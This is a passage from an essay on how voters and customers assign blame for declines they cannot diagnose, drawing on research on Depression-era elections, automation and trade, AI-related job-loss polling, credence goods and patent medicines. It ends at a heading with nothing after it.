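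Whether anger about the Depression removed Hoover is disputed. In Pacific Standard's *The Latest Poll Results—From 1932*, the political scientist Helmut Norpoth argues that the Democrats won votes by promising to end Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, which Hoover defended. That promise may well have helped them, but it cannot explain why voters in Britain and Sweden also changed their governments.

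Roosevelt's landslide in 1936 seems to have reflected both rising incomes and approval of his New Deal, a programme of public spending, regulation and social insurance. Bartels points out that the landslide was concentrated in states where incomes had grown in the months before the vote. He thinks Roosevelt would probably have lost if the recession of 1938 had come two years earlier. *Policy and Performance in the New Deal Realignment* (Caughey, Dougal and Schickler, 2020) used opinion polls from 1936 to 1952 and found that both incomes and policy mattered. Among people who had voted the same way in 1932, those who backed Roosevelt in 1936 were 18 points more likely than his opponent's supporters to approve of the new old-age insurance.

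Some of these people may have adopted the view because their candidate held it. But a state's support for New Deal policies around 1940 predicted its presidential vote 70 years later at least as well as its vote in 1940, which a short boom could hardly explain. Caughey and colleagues mention evidence that incomes grew partly because of where the government spent New Deal money. If so, a voter who looked only at her income was partly judging the policy without knowing it. But the government had sent some of that money to states where it needed votes, so her income showed what the policy had done for her state better than what it had done for the country.

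Removing the incumbent could also do great harm. German voters rejected all the mainstream parties, and the Nazis took power. The economy improved there too, but voters could no longer remove the government. According to a review on the History News Network, new governments elsewhere also brought some harmful policies. In the United States, these included laws that organised industries into cartels and restricted farm production to raise food prices while millions were struggling to pay for basic necessities.

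Something similar happened after the financial crisis of 2008. Bartels's *Elections in hard times*, published by IPPR, examined 31 parliamentary elections in rich democracies between 2007 and early 2011. The expected change in the governing party's vote share differed by almost 23 points between the slowest-growing and fastest-growing countries. During the worst three years, right-wing governments lost an average of 3.5 points. Left-wing governments lost 3.6, leaving out Hungary and Ireland, where scandals and austerity had made the losses much larger. Four centrist coalitions lost the most, 12.7 points on average. This fits badly with the theory of clarity, under which voters find coalitions harder to blame, though four cases are too few to overturn it.

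Lindvall argues that ideology does matter, and that the direction voters move depends on how long a downturn lasts. A short downturn mainly affects people at the margins, and some middle-income voters move to the right because they fear higher taxes to support those people. A long one affects many more people and makes a move to the left more likely. If he is right, voters in a long decline may choose more protection from its effects even if they don't know its cause.

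### What voters remember

Whether a government is re-elected also depends on when the election falls. Spain's socialists won re-election in March 2008, just before the recession, while Portugal's lost their majority in September 2009, just after the recession's worst point. Bartels's measure of growth gives the last year before an election twice the weight of the year before that and excludes earlier years.

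Suppose the economy grows by 3% a year for three years under one government and by 1% in the fourth. Under another, it grows by 1% a year for three years and by 3% in the fourth. The first government leaves the country about 10% richer and the second about 6%. But with Bartels's weights, voters credit the first with average growth of 1.7% and the second with 2.3%, so they prefer the government under which the economy grew less. Between the Second World War and 2008, incomes in the United States grew more under Democratic presidents overall but more under Republican ones in election years. Bartels estimates that this difference in timing was large enough to decide the elections of 1952, 1968 and 2000.

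Laboratory experiments also suggest that voters misjudge incumbents. In experiments that Huber, Hill and Lenz published in 2012, participants decided whether to keep or replace an "incumbent" based on the payments they had received. They gave too much weight to recent payments and were influenced by the result of an unrelated lottery. The lottery is better evidence of error than the shark attacks are, because the researchers knew it had nothing to do with the incumbent. But a laboratory has no opposition party to remind people of the earlier payments.

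Voters' short memories are a particular problem when a decline is slow. If waits at the town's clinic grow by one week a year, the last year before an election looks much like the one before it. The health authority could also hire temporary doctors in the spring before the election, and voters might mistake a brief drop in waits for a lasting improvement.

### What a shock can reveal

Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018) argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that a sensible voter may respond to events the incumbent did not cause, although most of this research assumes otherwise. A mayor does not cause a hurricane, for example, but the damage depends on how well she has maintained the drains and prepared for emergencies.

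Suppose two-thirds of incumbents and half of challengers are good, and voters can tell whether their incumbent is good only after a hurricane. Without a hurricane, they re-elect every incumbent, and four towns in six have a good official. After a hurricane, they keep the good incumbents and replace the rest with challengers, which raises the figure to five in six. A researcher who saw that a third of incumbents lost their jobs after hurricanes might mistakenly conclude that the voters were irrational.

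A disaster can also help incumbents. If only one incumbent in three were good, voters would replace them all in calm weather, but after a hurricane they would keep the one in three who had prepared well. Ashworth and colleagues therefore argue that researchers cannot judge voters just by checking whether disasters change how people vote.

They make the point with a simple formula for how well things go under an incumbent:

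*g* = (*θ* − *ω*)*ᵏ* + *ε*

Here *g* is the result voters see, *θ* the incumbent's quality, *ω* the severity of the disaster and *ε* luck. If *k* is 1, a disaster lowers the results of good and bad incumbents by the same amount. Voters can add that amount back, so the disaster should not change an incumbent's chances of re-election.

Now let *k* be ½, and let quality be 2 for a good incumbent and 1 for a bad one. Without a disaster, their results average 1.41 and 1, a gap of 0.41 that is easily lost in luck. A disaster of severity 1 lowers the averages to 1 and 0, which more than doubles the gap, so voters learn more about whom they elected. If *k* is greater than 1, the gap shrinks in a disaster and voters learn less. Ashworth and colleagues see no reason to assume in advance that *k* is 1, the only value for which the usual test of rationality works.

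This reply shows that punishing an incumbent after a shock can be reasonable, but not that voters usually have good reasons for doing so. It applies much better to hurricanes than to shark attacks, because a president in 1916 had no shark defences for an attack to test. It does not apply to the laboratory lottery. The formula also assumes that voters know how severe the disaster was, but the town's residents do not know what has harmed their clinic or how badly. They therefore cannot tell a bad manager in normal conditions from a good one in terrible conditions.

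### When dismissal selects and when it only rotates

Residents can partly overcome this difficulty without finding the cause by comparing their town with others that face the same conditions. Suppose waits have grown by five weeks in the town but by only two weeks in similar towns with the same funding formula. Something local probably explains the other three weeks, and new people in charge of local services may be able to address it. If waits have grown by five weeks in all the towns, the people who run this one are probably not the reason. Voting them out will then change the government without shortening waits, unless their replacements can change something that all the towns share. The comparison can mislead because similar towns may differ in ways nobody has noticed, but it is much easier to make than a diagnosis.

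However, many people do not look for such comparisons, because they tend to explain results by the character of whoever is in charge. Psychologists call this the *fundamental attribution error*. In a 1967 experiment, American students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and rated how much each writer really supported him, on a scale from 10 to 70. Even when the researchers had assigned the writers' sides by lottery, the students rated the pro-Castro writers at 44 and the anti-Castro writers at 23. Voters may make the same mistake about politicians. For instance, governors of oil-producing states are more likely to win re-election when the world price of oil goes up.

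Glaeser and Ponzetto (2017), in *Fundamental Errors in the Voting Booth*, modeled voters who underestimate the role of luck and found that this mistake can improve how officials behave. Suppose voters care equally about roads and clinics, and money does equal good in both. Luck explains 20% of the variation in how well roads turn out and 80% for clinics. If voters know this, they learn little about an official from the state of the clinics, so she spends four times as much on roads as on clinics. If voters believe luck matters only half as much as it does, they give her more credit for good clinics, so she spends only one and a half times as much on roads, which is closer to the equal split that would serve voters best.

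But the same voters re-elect lucky officials over able ones. Because they think results depend on character, they see little point in changing the rules under which officials work. In the model, they respond to widespread corruption by electing new leaders who seem honest, when they should reform what tempts leaders to be corrupt. They are also too willing to let a leader who has behaved well rule permanently, since they expect him to keep behaving well without elections.

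The model's most worrying finding for the town is that voters pay too little for a free press because they think they can already judge a politician by results. Residents who are sure that the clinic just needs better people would have little interest in the health authority's records, so the funding formula could stay in place through one council after another.

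## Whom voters blame for losses from automation, trade and failing services

A resident who votes out the council over long clinic waits blames the wrong officials, though they do run public services. People may also blame someone who has nothing to do with the problem. Automation offers a way to test how often this happens, because economists attribute a large share of lost factory jobs to machines, while politicians talk far more about imports and immigrants. If people blame the wrong target when they can't see the cause, workers threatened by automation should be unusually hostile to trade and immigration.

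### Workers whose jobs a computer could do

Wu (2022), in *Misattributed blame*, looked for this pattern in the 2016 American National Election Studies, a national survey of voters. Wu matched people's own descriptions of their work to occupations, and each occupation to a published estimate of how likely computers were to take it over, from 0 for a job no computer could do to 1 for a job one could do entirely. The comparison controlled for education, income, age, party, nationalism and hostility to other ethnic groups, as well as the number of immigrants in each person's district and competition from imports in their industry.

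Workers at higher risk were more likely to want less immigration and to oppose trade agreements, with coefficients of 0.46 for immigration and 0.32 for trade. A coefficient of 0.46 multiplies the odds by about 1.58, so if half the workers in the safest jobs wanted less immigration, 61% of otherwise similar workers in the riskiest jobs would too. For trade, the share would rise from 50% to 58%. These effects are moderate. On immigration, the difference between the safest and riskiest jobs is about as large as the difference associated with a step and a half along the survey's scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. Wu found no clear link between risk and views on companies moving work abroad, perhaps because 70% of people already wanted the government to discourage it.

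Wu infers blame from people's opinions about policy, and workers in risky jobs may hold those opinions for reasons the survey did not measure. The coefficients were 0.82 and 0.75 before Wu controlled for education, party and other differences between workers. Those differences explain roughly half of the link between job risk and opinion, and unmeasured ones could explain more of it.

Some workers whose jobs are easy to automate may be right to worry about trade, because imports threaten their jobs too. Wu therefore repeated the analysis with people whose work cannot be imported, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. Those at higher risk from computers still opposed trade more (coefficient 0.35). This is Wu's best evidence that people are blaming the wrong thing, although a waiter in a factory town does lose customers when imports close the factory. The test is less useful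 for immigration, because immigrants can compete for jobs such as waiting tables.

When people were asked to name the country's most important problem, only three of their 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. Wu suggests that this is partly because a factory closing and moving abroad makes a better news photograph than machines replacing workers, which happens out of public view.

### When people hear about the machines

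If these workers are mistaken, correct information might change their minds. The political scientist Baobao Zhang tested this in three experiments, described in Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear*. People who learned that automation was a much greater risk to jobs than trade or immigration still opposed both, and their support for retraining programmes did not increase.

Zhang concluded that economic anxiety might not be the main reason people supported Donald Trump, and that some may feel threatened by immigrants and foreigners. In that case they never blamed immigrants for lost jobs, and there was no mistake to correct. But a short text may be too weak to undo years of news about trade, and a worker cannot tell from a fact about the national economy what happened to her own job. The experiments are therefore better evidence that misplaced blame is hard to correct quickly than that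 it does not exist.

Zhang and Anil Menon later showed people forecasts of when AI would transform the economy, with dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. People who saw an early date became slightly more anxious about their jobs but no more supportive of retraining, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Using AI may affect people's policy views more than reading about it does. In an experiment with 1,041 British adults, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024) found that people who had used generative AI became more supportive of progressive social policy, even though they felt no more at risk.

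*Why Populists Neglect Automation* (Chaudoin and Mangini 2021) explains hostility to trade without assuming that voters are wrong about what causes job losses. Some voters want their country to be as self-sufficient as possible. They dislike imports for destroying jobs and for making the country depend on foreigners. American robots destroy jobs too, but they also give the country something to export, so these voters hesitate to restrict them. Politicians can therefore unite these voters by attacking imports but would divide them by attacking robots. By April 2020, Trump had used the words "trade" or "tariff" in at least 528 tweets, and "automation", "robot" or "technology" in 29.

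In autumn 2020 Chaudoin and Mangini showed 3,154 Americans an invented news article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. Depending on the version, the company was replacing workers with American technology, replacing them with foreign technology, moving the jobs abroad or moving them to another state. People then rated three responses from 0 to 100: higher unemployment benefits, tariffs on cars and limits on automation.

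The table shows how people divided their support among the three responses.

| Cause of the layoffs | Benefits | Tariffs | Limits on automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| American technology | 39.5% | 32.3% | 28.2% |
| Foreign technology | 37.4% | 32.0% | 30.5% |
| Jobs moved abroad | 36.4% | 33.8% | 29.8% |

As Chaudoin and Mangini expected, people were more willing to restrict foreign machines than American ones, although both had eliminated the same jobs. If Chaudoin and Mangini are right, showing voters that machines eliminated jobs will not necessarily make them oppose machines.

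The differences are small, however. Support for tariffs was almost as high when respondents read that American machines had taken the jobs as when they read that the jobs had gone abroad. At the end of the survey, only 63% could pick the main reason for the layoffs from a list of four, a few minutes after reading an article that gave it. Some of the others were probably just careless, but people can also be careless when they read a newspaper.

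### Imports, robots and lost services at the ballot box

Chinese imports are a useful comparison because voters who blamed them were often right. Imports from China grew rapidly after 2000 and closed many American factories. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), the economist David Autor and colleagues found that places whose industries faced more of this competition moved towards the Republicans in presidential elections and became more likely to send a Republican to Congress.

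But counties with a white majority became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while counties with a minority population in the majority became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. Moderate Democrats did worse in both. As in the Depression, voters who had suffered the same kind of loss chose opposite remedies, so some of them must have supported a poor one even though they had correctly identified the cause.

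In a separate note on the 2016 election, the same economists estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania if competition from Chinese imports had grown half as much. Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen then estimated that she would also have won them if the use of industrial robots had stopped growing a few years earlier. Both estimates could be correct, because Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so anything that changed a few votes in a hundred would have decided the result. Such estimates therefore make a cause look more important than it was.

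Robots are a clearer case of voters blaming the wrong cause. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, estimating each person's exposure to robots from her background and the jobs in her region. People who were more exposed were more likely to vote for the radical right, whose parties campaigned mainly against immigration and had little to offer on robots. The evidence on automation is mixed, though. Chaudoin and Mangini mention work by the political scientist Jane Gingrich, who found that automation also increased support for mainstream politicians.

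The closest parallel to the town's clinic is an Italian reform that reduced access to public services in municipalities with fewer than 5,000 residents. In *Geographies of discontent* (2024), Cremaschi and colleagues compare small towns that lost services with others that did not, and report that support for the far right in national elections grew more in the affected towns. Residents there also became more worried about immigration, and far-right parties increasingly linked immigration with public services in their speeches.

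The reform had nothing to do with immigration, but residents in a waiting room can see the other patients more easily than a rule about how municipalities share their staff. Like the workers in the surveys, people in these towns had a real grievance, and someone offered them an explanation they could check against what they saw. Immigrants do use services, and an influx of new patients can lengthen a queue if nobody hires more doctors, which makes the explanation more believable in places where it is false.

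Cuts to welfare had similar effects in Britain. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), the economist Thiemo Fetzer found that support for the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union, rose more in areas where residents had lost more money to the cuts. The British government, rather than the European Union, had made these cuts, and Fetzer concluded that without them Britain might have voted to stay in 2016.

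All this work treats a vote for the far right as a response to lost income or services, but some voters may be responding to the loss of other things that work gives them. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asks why workers displaced by technology turn to right-wing populists even in countries that compensate them. He surveyed 8,234 working-age people in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Only 26% valued their job mainly for the pay, while the rest valued it mainly for its purpose, company or status. In this second group, the sense that the political system was rigged rose most steeply with the expectation that AI would damage their industry.

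If such people vote for a party that promises to restore their standing, they are not necessarily confused about who took their income. Jacobs's results are correlations, and pessimistic people may expect the worst of both AI and politics. Even so, he gives a reason to be careful before calling a vote misdirected, because an outsider who assumes that the grievance is about money will think the remedy does not fit it, while the voter would see no mismatch.

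### Whether the votes brought a remedy

Trump imposed the tariffs he had promised. Autor, Beck, Dorn and Hanson found in *Help for the Heartland?* (2024) that those of 2018 and 2019 neither raised nor lowered employment in the protected industries. Retaliatory tariffs from other countries reduced American employment, mainly in farming, and government subsidies offset only part of the loss. Yet people in the places the tariffs were meant to protect became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020.

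This is a problem for the view that voters need only punish bad results. A placebo reform gets credit because conditions improve by chance, but here employment had not improved. Voters may have been rewarding a president for taking their side, which is closer to Edelman's idea that large groups settle for symbols. They had also identified a real cause, but by 2018 many of the factories had been closed for a decade, and taxing imports did not bring them back.

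*Populist Leaders and the Economy* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2023) provides the broadest evidence on populist governments in general. It identifies 51 populist presidents and prime ministers who held office between 1900 and 2020. After 15 years, GDP per head was 10% lower than a plausible estimate of what it would have been without a populist, a loss of about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. Trade tended to shrink under these leaders, economies became less stable, and courts and other checks on the government grew weaker.

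The estimate depends on a counterfactual that Funke and colleagues build from countries whose economies had behaved similarly beforehand. But people often turn to populists because they sense a decline that the figures don't yet show. If they are right, the country was already heading for worse than its past growth suggested, and the estimate includes some losses the populist didn't cause. This could account for part of the 10%, but hardly for all of it across so many countries. Some voters might accept a smaller economy to get something else they wanted, such as a fairer one, but weaker courts and elections make it harder to remove a leader who fails to deliver it.

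A list of leaders also leaves out populists who never took power but still changed policy. In the early 1890s American farmers were getting less for their crops every year while their debts stayed the same. Many joined the People's Party, whose members called themselves Populists. At a convention in Omaha in 1892 they demanded a graduated income tax, direct election of senators, public ownership of the railways and unlimited coinage of silver. Congress passed an income tax in 1894, but the Supreme Court struck it down the next year. The party had faded by 1900, but in 1913 constitutional amendments allowed a federal income tax and required the direct election of senators, and both have lasted for more than a century.

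The Populists' main remedy for falling prices was silver, which would have increased the money supply. They lost that fight in the 1896 election, but prices then rose anyway because miners found new gold and chemists worked out how to extract more of it from ore. The Populists did obtain two other remedies. One of them, the income tax, gave them some relief because it allowed Congress to rely less on tariffs, which had made the goods farmers bought more expensive.

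The Populists' success is evidence for the first position, but it came slowly, and they had a written list of demands as well as anger. Democrats and progressive Republicans eventually adopted those demands. The town's residents would have to agree on a similar list before they could copy the Populists, though they would not need to be right about everything on it.

### Who gets the blame for weak hiring

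American workers now face a decline that is hard to trace. In 2026 employers have laid off and hired very few people. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports that 48% of adults were very concerned in early October about people being unable to find work, up from 27% in July 2022. Half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* reports that in June 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Public concern about technology has therefore grown a great deal since 2016, when almost nobody mentioned it.

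These questions are about fears and expectations, and someone who expects AI to take jobs may still blame a politician or an employer for it. Americans have a clearer culprit for high prices. PBS News' *Most Americans blame Trump for high prices* (2026) describes a poll in which 65% attributed high costs more to Trump's policies than to factors outside his control. They could point to specific decisions, because he had raised tariffs and gone to war with Iran, whereas nobody announces a decision to hire fewer people across a whole economy.

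People who want an explanation can also blame AI. In a poll of 18- to 34-year-olds reported in Talev's *Youth poll* (2026), 3% said an employer had replaced them with AI, and another 24% said this had happened to someone they knew. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs the polling firm, thought it was easy to blame "one faceless thing". NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes Irene Chang, an engineering graduate who sent about 450 applications and had 19 interviews without an offer. Employers are unlikely to tell her why they didn't hire her. Many graduates in her position suspect AI, but economists are less sure.

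Early in 2026, the polling company Gallup asked laid-off workers to explain in their own words why they had lost their jobs. Only 1% named AI as the main reason, James and Pendell report in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, while many cited restructuring or cost-cutting. James and Pendell point out that AI may have influenced those decisions without anyone telling the workers. Graduates could therefore be blaming AI for the effects of a slow economy, while laid-off workers could be blaming a reorganisation for job losses that AI helped cause.

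Fear of AI has not replaced older explanations for job losses. In a CBS News poll, most Americans thought AI would reduce jobs, but many, especially supporters of deportation, also thought that citizens and legal immigrants would take the jobs of deported people.

Politicians have so far done little to turn worry about AI into votes. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. 64% wanted politicians to act on automation and AI, and 45% said they were willing to sign a petition about it, but only around 3% did. Only 24% knew that chatbots work by prediction, so most people who wanted action would have struggled to say what it should address.

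The researchers also showed some people an invented political statement about AI. A pessimistic statement, which promised to protect workers, raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. Optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. People also tended to move away from the view they had started with, which makes it harder for a politician to rally one side against another. Battiston and colleagues think this may explain why parties avoid the subject. They add that earlier work by Borwein and colleagues found that offshoring made voters favour candidates who promised to protect workers, but automation and AI did not. The survey is two years old, and people's fears about jobs have grown since.

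### How many jobs AI has taken

Whether people are wrong to blame AI depends on how much of the weak hiring it caused. In the most widely quoted count, Goldman Sachs economists found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. By comparison, employers laid off 1.6 million people in total in September 2026.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the count includes a layoff only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason. It leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The town's warehouse, which has stopped replacing its workers, would add nothing to the total even if its planning program had made every decision not to replace someone.

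Goldman's economists also modelled the net effect, and in June they estimated it at about 11,000 lost jobs a month in the industries that AI affects. That is tiny compared with the 5.4 million people employers hired in September. But total employment was barely changing, and it fell by 6,000 in November, so 11,000 jobs could determine whether employment rose or fell in a given month. The economists also estimate that construction connected with data centres employs 319,000 more people than the normal trend would suggest. Those jobs last only until the buildings are finished, and few will suit people such as laid-off graphic designers.

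It is quite plausible that 24% of young adults know somebody who lost a job to AI, even if Goldman's count of 208,000 is right. If the layoffs fell evenly across the workforce, someone who knows 200 workers would have about a 23% chance of knowing one of the people laid off. The 3% who said it had happened to them are harder to explain, because they would represent more than two million Americans under 35, about ten times Goldman's count for all ages. Either many of them are mistaken about why they lost their jobs, or employers are replacing far more people than they admit.

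Employers' statements cannot establish how many job losses AI causes. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that companies blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. A change in AI's usefulness cannot explain a 97% fall in five months. A few large employers may have made most of the cuts in May, or companies may have become less willing to name AI. Companies can also have reasons to exaggerate AI's role, since a manager who is losing customers may prefer to tell investors that he is investing in technology. Andy Challenger, an executive at the consultancy, suggested in April that companies are spending the money for these jobs on AI, whether or not it does the work. If a company cuts a job to pay for computer chips, the worker has lost it because of AI even though no machine replaced her.

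*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a disagreement over how AI will affect jobs. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expect people's work to shift towards checking and supervising AI output. Goldman's economists still expect large job losses, which they think have only been delayed, and one of them, Joseph Briggs, estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers.

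Briggs also found that automation reduces employment most when the economy is weak. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. A clerk who lost her job in 2008 had good reason to blame the banks, and may never have learned that software kept the job from coming back. If AI follows the same pattern, most of its effect on jobs will come during a recession, when voters already have reason to punish the government.

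## Can customers correct a decline that every seller shares?

A customer can leave a shop without knowing what made it worse, whereas a worker who cannot tell whether she lost her job to software or a recession has to decide what to blame before she can vote against it. Suppose a town has three supermarkets with 1,000 customers each, and the fruit at one of them starts to spoil within a day because its cold store is faulty. If 100 of its customers move to the other two, its sales fall by about a tenth, even if none of those customers knows about the cold store. The manager may not know about it either, but he can see that his rivals are not losing trade, so he has a reason to look for a fault in his own shop.

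In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman added that the loss of customers must be neither too large nor too small. If everyone left at once, the shop would close before the manager found the fault, so it needs some customers who notice quickly and leave, and others who stay and keep it in business. The loss must also hurt the seller. Hirschman had watched Nigeria's railways lose freight to lorries without improving, because the state covered the losses and the shippers who left were the ones who would have complained most forcefully.

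### When customers change places

Now suppose the fruit spoils at all three supermarkets because they buy it from the same wholesaler. Each shop loses 100 dissatisfied customers a year, and 50 of them go to each of the other two. Each shop therefore gains 100 customers and still has 1,000. Although 300 people switch shops each year, no manager sees his sales fall. If every customer has the same one-in-ten chance of leaving each year, about 65% will have switched at least once after ten years. An official who saw that much switching could easily mistake it for healthy competition.

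This is Hirschman's limiting case. He thought such competition could even suit producers, because customers who might have complained instead keep looking for a better product that nobody makes. If one company owned all three shops, the same 300 people would have nowhere else to go, and some of them would write to the head office. Evidence from airlines fits this. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) found that people sent more tweets to major US airlines when punctuality got worse, especially where the airline ran a large share of the flights. Those passengers knew what was wrong, though, and people with a vaguer grievance may complain less.

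The supermarkets could find out fairly cheaply what is wrong. A manager with a loyalty-card scheme can see that 100 customers have left even though 100 others have arrived, and if he asks both groups why they moved, they will all mention fruit. But he then learns of the problem through voice (what customers tell him) rather than exit, and this works here because they can say what is wrong with the fruit.

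### When buyers cannot judge what they bought

In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term *credence good* for a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. A driver whose car is running again does not know whether it needed all the new parts. The mechanic can do more than the car needs (overtreatment), do too little to fix it (undertreatment) or bill her for work he did not do (overcharging). *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

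An experiment with 936 students, in groups of four buyers and four sellers, tested possible safeguards. In each of 16 rounds, a buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or major, and only the seller could find out which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and cured minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and cured both kinds. A cured buyer gained 10 points, less the price. An uncured buyer gained nothing and still paid. Anyone who stayed out of the market got 1.6 points.

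The researchers then added safeguards, alone and in combination. Under *liability*, the seller had to cure the problem. Under *verifiability*, buyers could see which treatment they had received, so the seller had to charge the right price for it. Under *reputation*, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and under *competition*, they could choose among all four sellers.

| Safeguards | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Buyer's average points |
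|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 88% | 1.00 |
| Liability | Impossible | 75% | 2.12 |
| Verifiability | 60% | Impossible | 1.06 |
| Reputation | 56% | 62% | 0.75 |
| Competition | 73% | 79% | 1.21 |
| Reputation and competition | 64% | 62% | 0.94 |
| Liability and competition | Impossible | 70% | 4.56 |

Without liability, buyers in all these versions would have done better to stay out of the market. Competition lowered the average price they paid from 7.08 to 5.35 points and brought many more of them into the market, but it did not make sellers treat them properly. The higher rate of undertreatment under competition may be due to chance, but there is a plausible reason for sellers to undertreat. Most buyers chose the seller who asked the least for the expensive treatment, and its average price in completed deals was 5.73 points, less than the 6 points it cost to provide.

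Verifiability failed for a similar reason. In theory, sellers should have charged 6 points for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one. They would then have earned 4 either way and had no reason to give the wrong one. Their most common choice was 6 and 8, which made the cheap treatment more profitable. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) proposed in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that drivers ask the mechanic to leave the replaced parts in the boot, but their later experiment suggests that this would not help much.

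Buyers often stayed out of the market after being undertreated. When neither liability nor competition protected them, only 32% bought in the next round, compared with 57% after a treatment that worked. But in the anonymous version they could not tell which seller had failed them, so they avoided honest and dishonest sellers alike, even though 27% of sellers had provided the right treatment in every round. Across the whole experiment, undertreatment became more common as sellers gained experience.

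Reputation might work better outside the laboratory, where buyers can share their experiences, although sellers can also inflate their ratings. The rarity of overtreatment in the experiment is also a poor guide to medicine, where insurers often pay and someone other than the doctor sets the fees. The larger difference from the town is that sellers in the experiment always knew what was wrong. Liability worked because they could provide the cure once they were required to, but perhaps nobody at the health authority knows how to shorten the waits.

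### Why worthless remedies keep selling

People can sell a cure even when nobody has one that works. Spiegler analysed this in *The Market for Quacks* (2006), where patients who do not understand the market rely on anecdotes. His *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (2017) applies the idea to racing tips. Each race has ten horses with equal chances, so no tipster can know anything useful. A customer remembers one past race and buys from the cheapest tipster who named the winner. If her own guess for that race was right, she relies on herself, which is free.

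With five tipsters, each backs a different horse and charges the full value of a correct prediction. There is a 50% chance that one of them named the winner of the race a customer remembers and a 90% chance that her own guess was wrong, so 45% of customers pay the full price for a worthless tip. With ten tipsters, someone names every winner and 90% of customers pay. Doubling the number of sellers doubles the waste because tipsters who back different horses do not compete for the same customer. Tipsters undercut one another until tips are free only when there are at least twenty of them and two or more back each horse.

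Competition therefore protects these customers once there are enough sellers, but harder problems require more sellers. If the races had twenty horses, the same twenty tipsters could all charge the full price again. People facing a decline that is very hard to explain are in the same position as those customers, because each seller of a remedy will have been right about something. Even free remedies may do harm if people who use them stop looking for one that works. Having some competent sellers does not drive out the rest. In *Becoming a bad doctor*, Szech (2011) modeled doctors who differ in how well they heal and found that even the worst still made a profit.

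Patent medicines in the United States may be the largest example. Troesken (2010), in *The Elasticity of Demand With Respect to Product Failures*, calculates that spending on them per person grew 114-fold between 1810 and 1939, after inflation, while GDP per person grew fivefold. Most of these medicines cured nothing. Troesken's explanation is that a customer whom a product cures stops buying, while one whom it fails tries another brand, so the number of people looking for a cure kept growing. He describes what a buyer will pay for the next bottle as

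willingness to pay = *V* / (*κ* + *f*)

where *V* is the value of a cure, *κ* the buyer's medical knowledge (1 for none) and *f* the number of failures she has seen. If a cure is worth $500 to someone with no medical knowledge, she will pay up to $250 after one failure and $125 after three. After 3,000 failures she will still pay 17 cents, and a manufacturer who can make a bottle for less than that can still sell to her. A new name on the bottle may persuade her to disregard some of the failures. Honest doctors were at a disadvantage because they told patients that some diseases had no cure.

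This argument depends heavily on the formula, in which a buyer's hope never reaches zero. Buyers who gave up after five failures would have ruined the industry. Some of the medicines also contained alcohol or opium, which could have given people other reasons to keep buying, though Troesken considers that explanation too. Still, his buyers behave much like Hirschman's, in that they leave one useless product for another and their departures never prompt anyone to make a better one.

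Leeson (2022), in *A Normal Market*, argues that buyers and sellers of patent medicines in England during the Industrial Revolution often had the same false information, so the sellers were not necessarily cheats. If he is right, punishing fraud would have done little for these patients, who needed somebody to discover what caused their diseases.

### Smaller packages and boycotts

A decline in quality can also be too slow for customers to react. A maker who cuts a packet from 500 to 450 grams at the same price raises the price per gram by 11%. Metin Çakır and Joseph Balagtas studied ice cream sales in Chicago and found that buyers responded only about a quarter as strongly to a smaller package as to a higher price. A label with the price per gram helps a shopper compare the brands on the shelf, but if every brand has shrunk its packets, she would have to remember last year's label to notice.

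Customers who do notice can organise a boycott, which combines exit with voice because the people who stop buying also announce why. A boycott usually needs a named firm, but a named product can be enough. In 2011 Israelis used Facebook to organise a boycott of cottage cheese, which had become much more expensive since the government stopped controlling its price in 2006. Igal Hendel, Saul Lach and Yossi Spiegel estimated that without the boycott, demand at its start would have been 30% higher. Prices fell at once and were still low more than six years later. Switching between dairies would not have achieved this, since they had all raised their prices. Boycotters instead refused the product altogether, so no dairy could gain the sales another lost. They did not need to agree on why the price had risen, because they could all see the price and eat something else.

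A boycott can also hurt people who cannot fix the problem. In 2003 some Americans stopped buying French wine because France opposed the invasion of Iraq, a decision French winegrowers did not make. Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie estimated that sales fell by 26% at the peak, though other economists found no effect once they allowed for seasonal changes.

### A discontent that economists cannot explain

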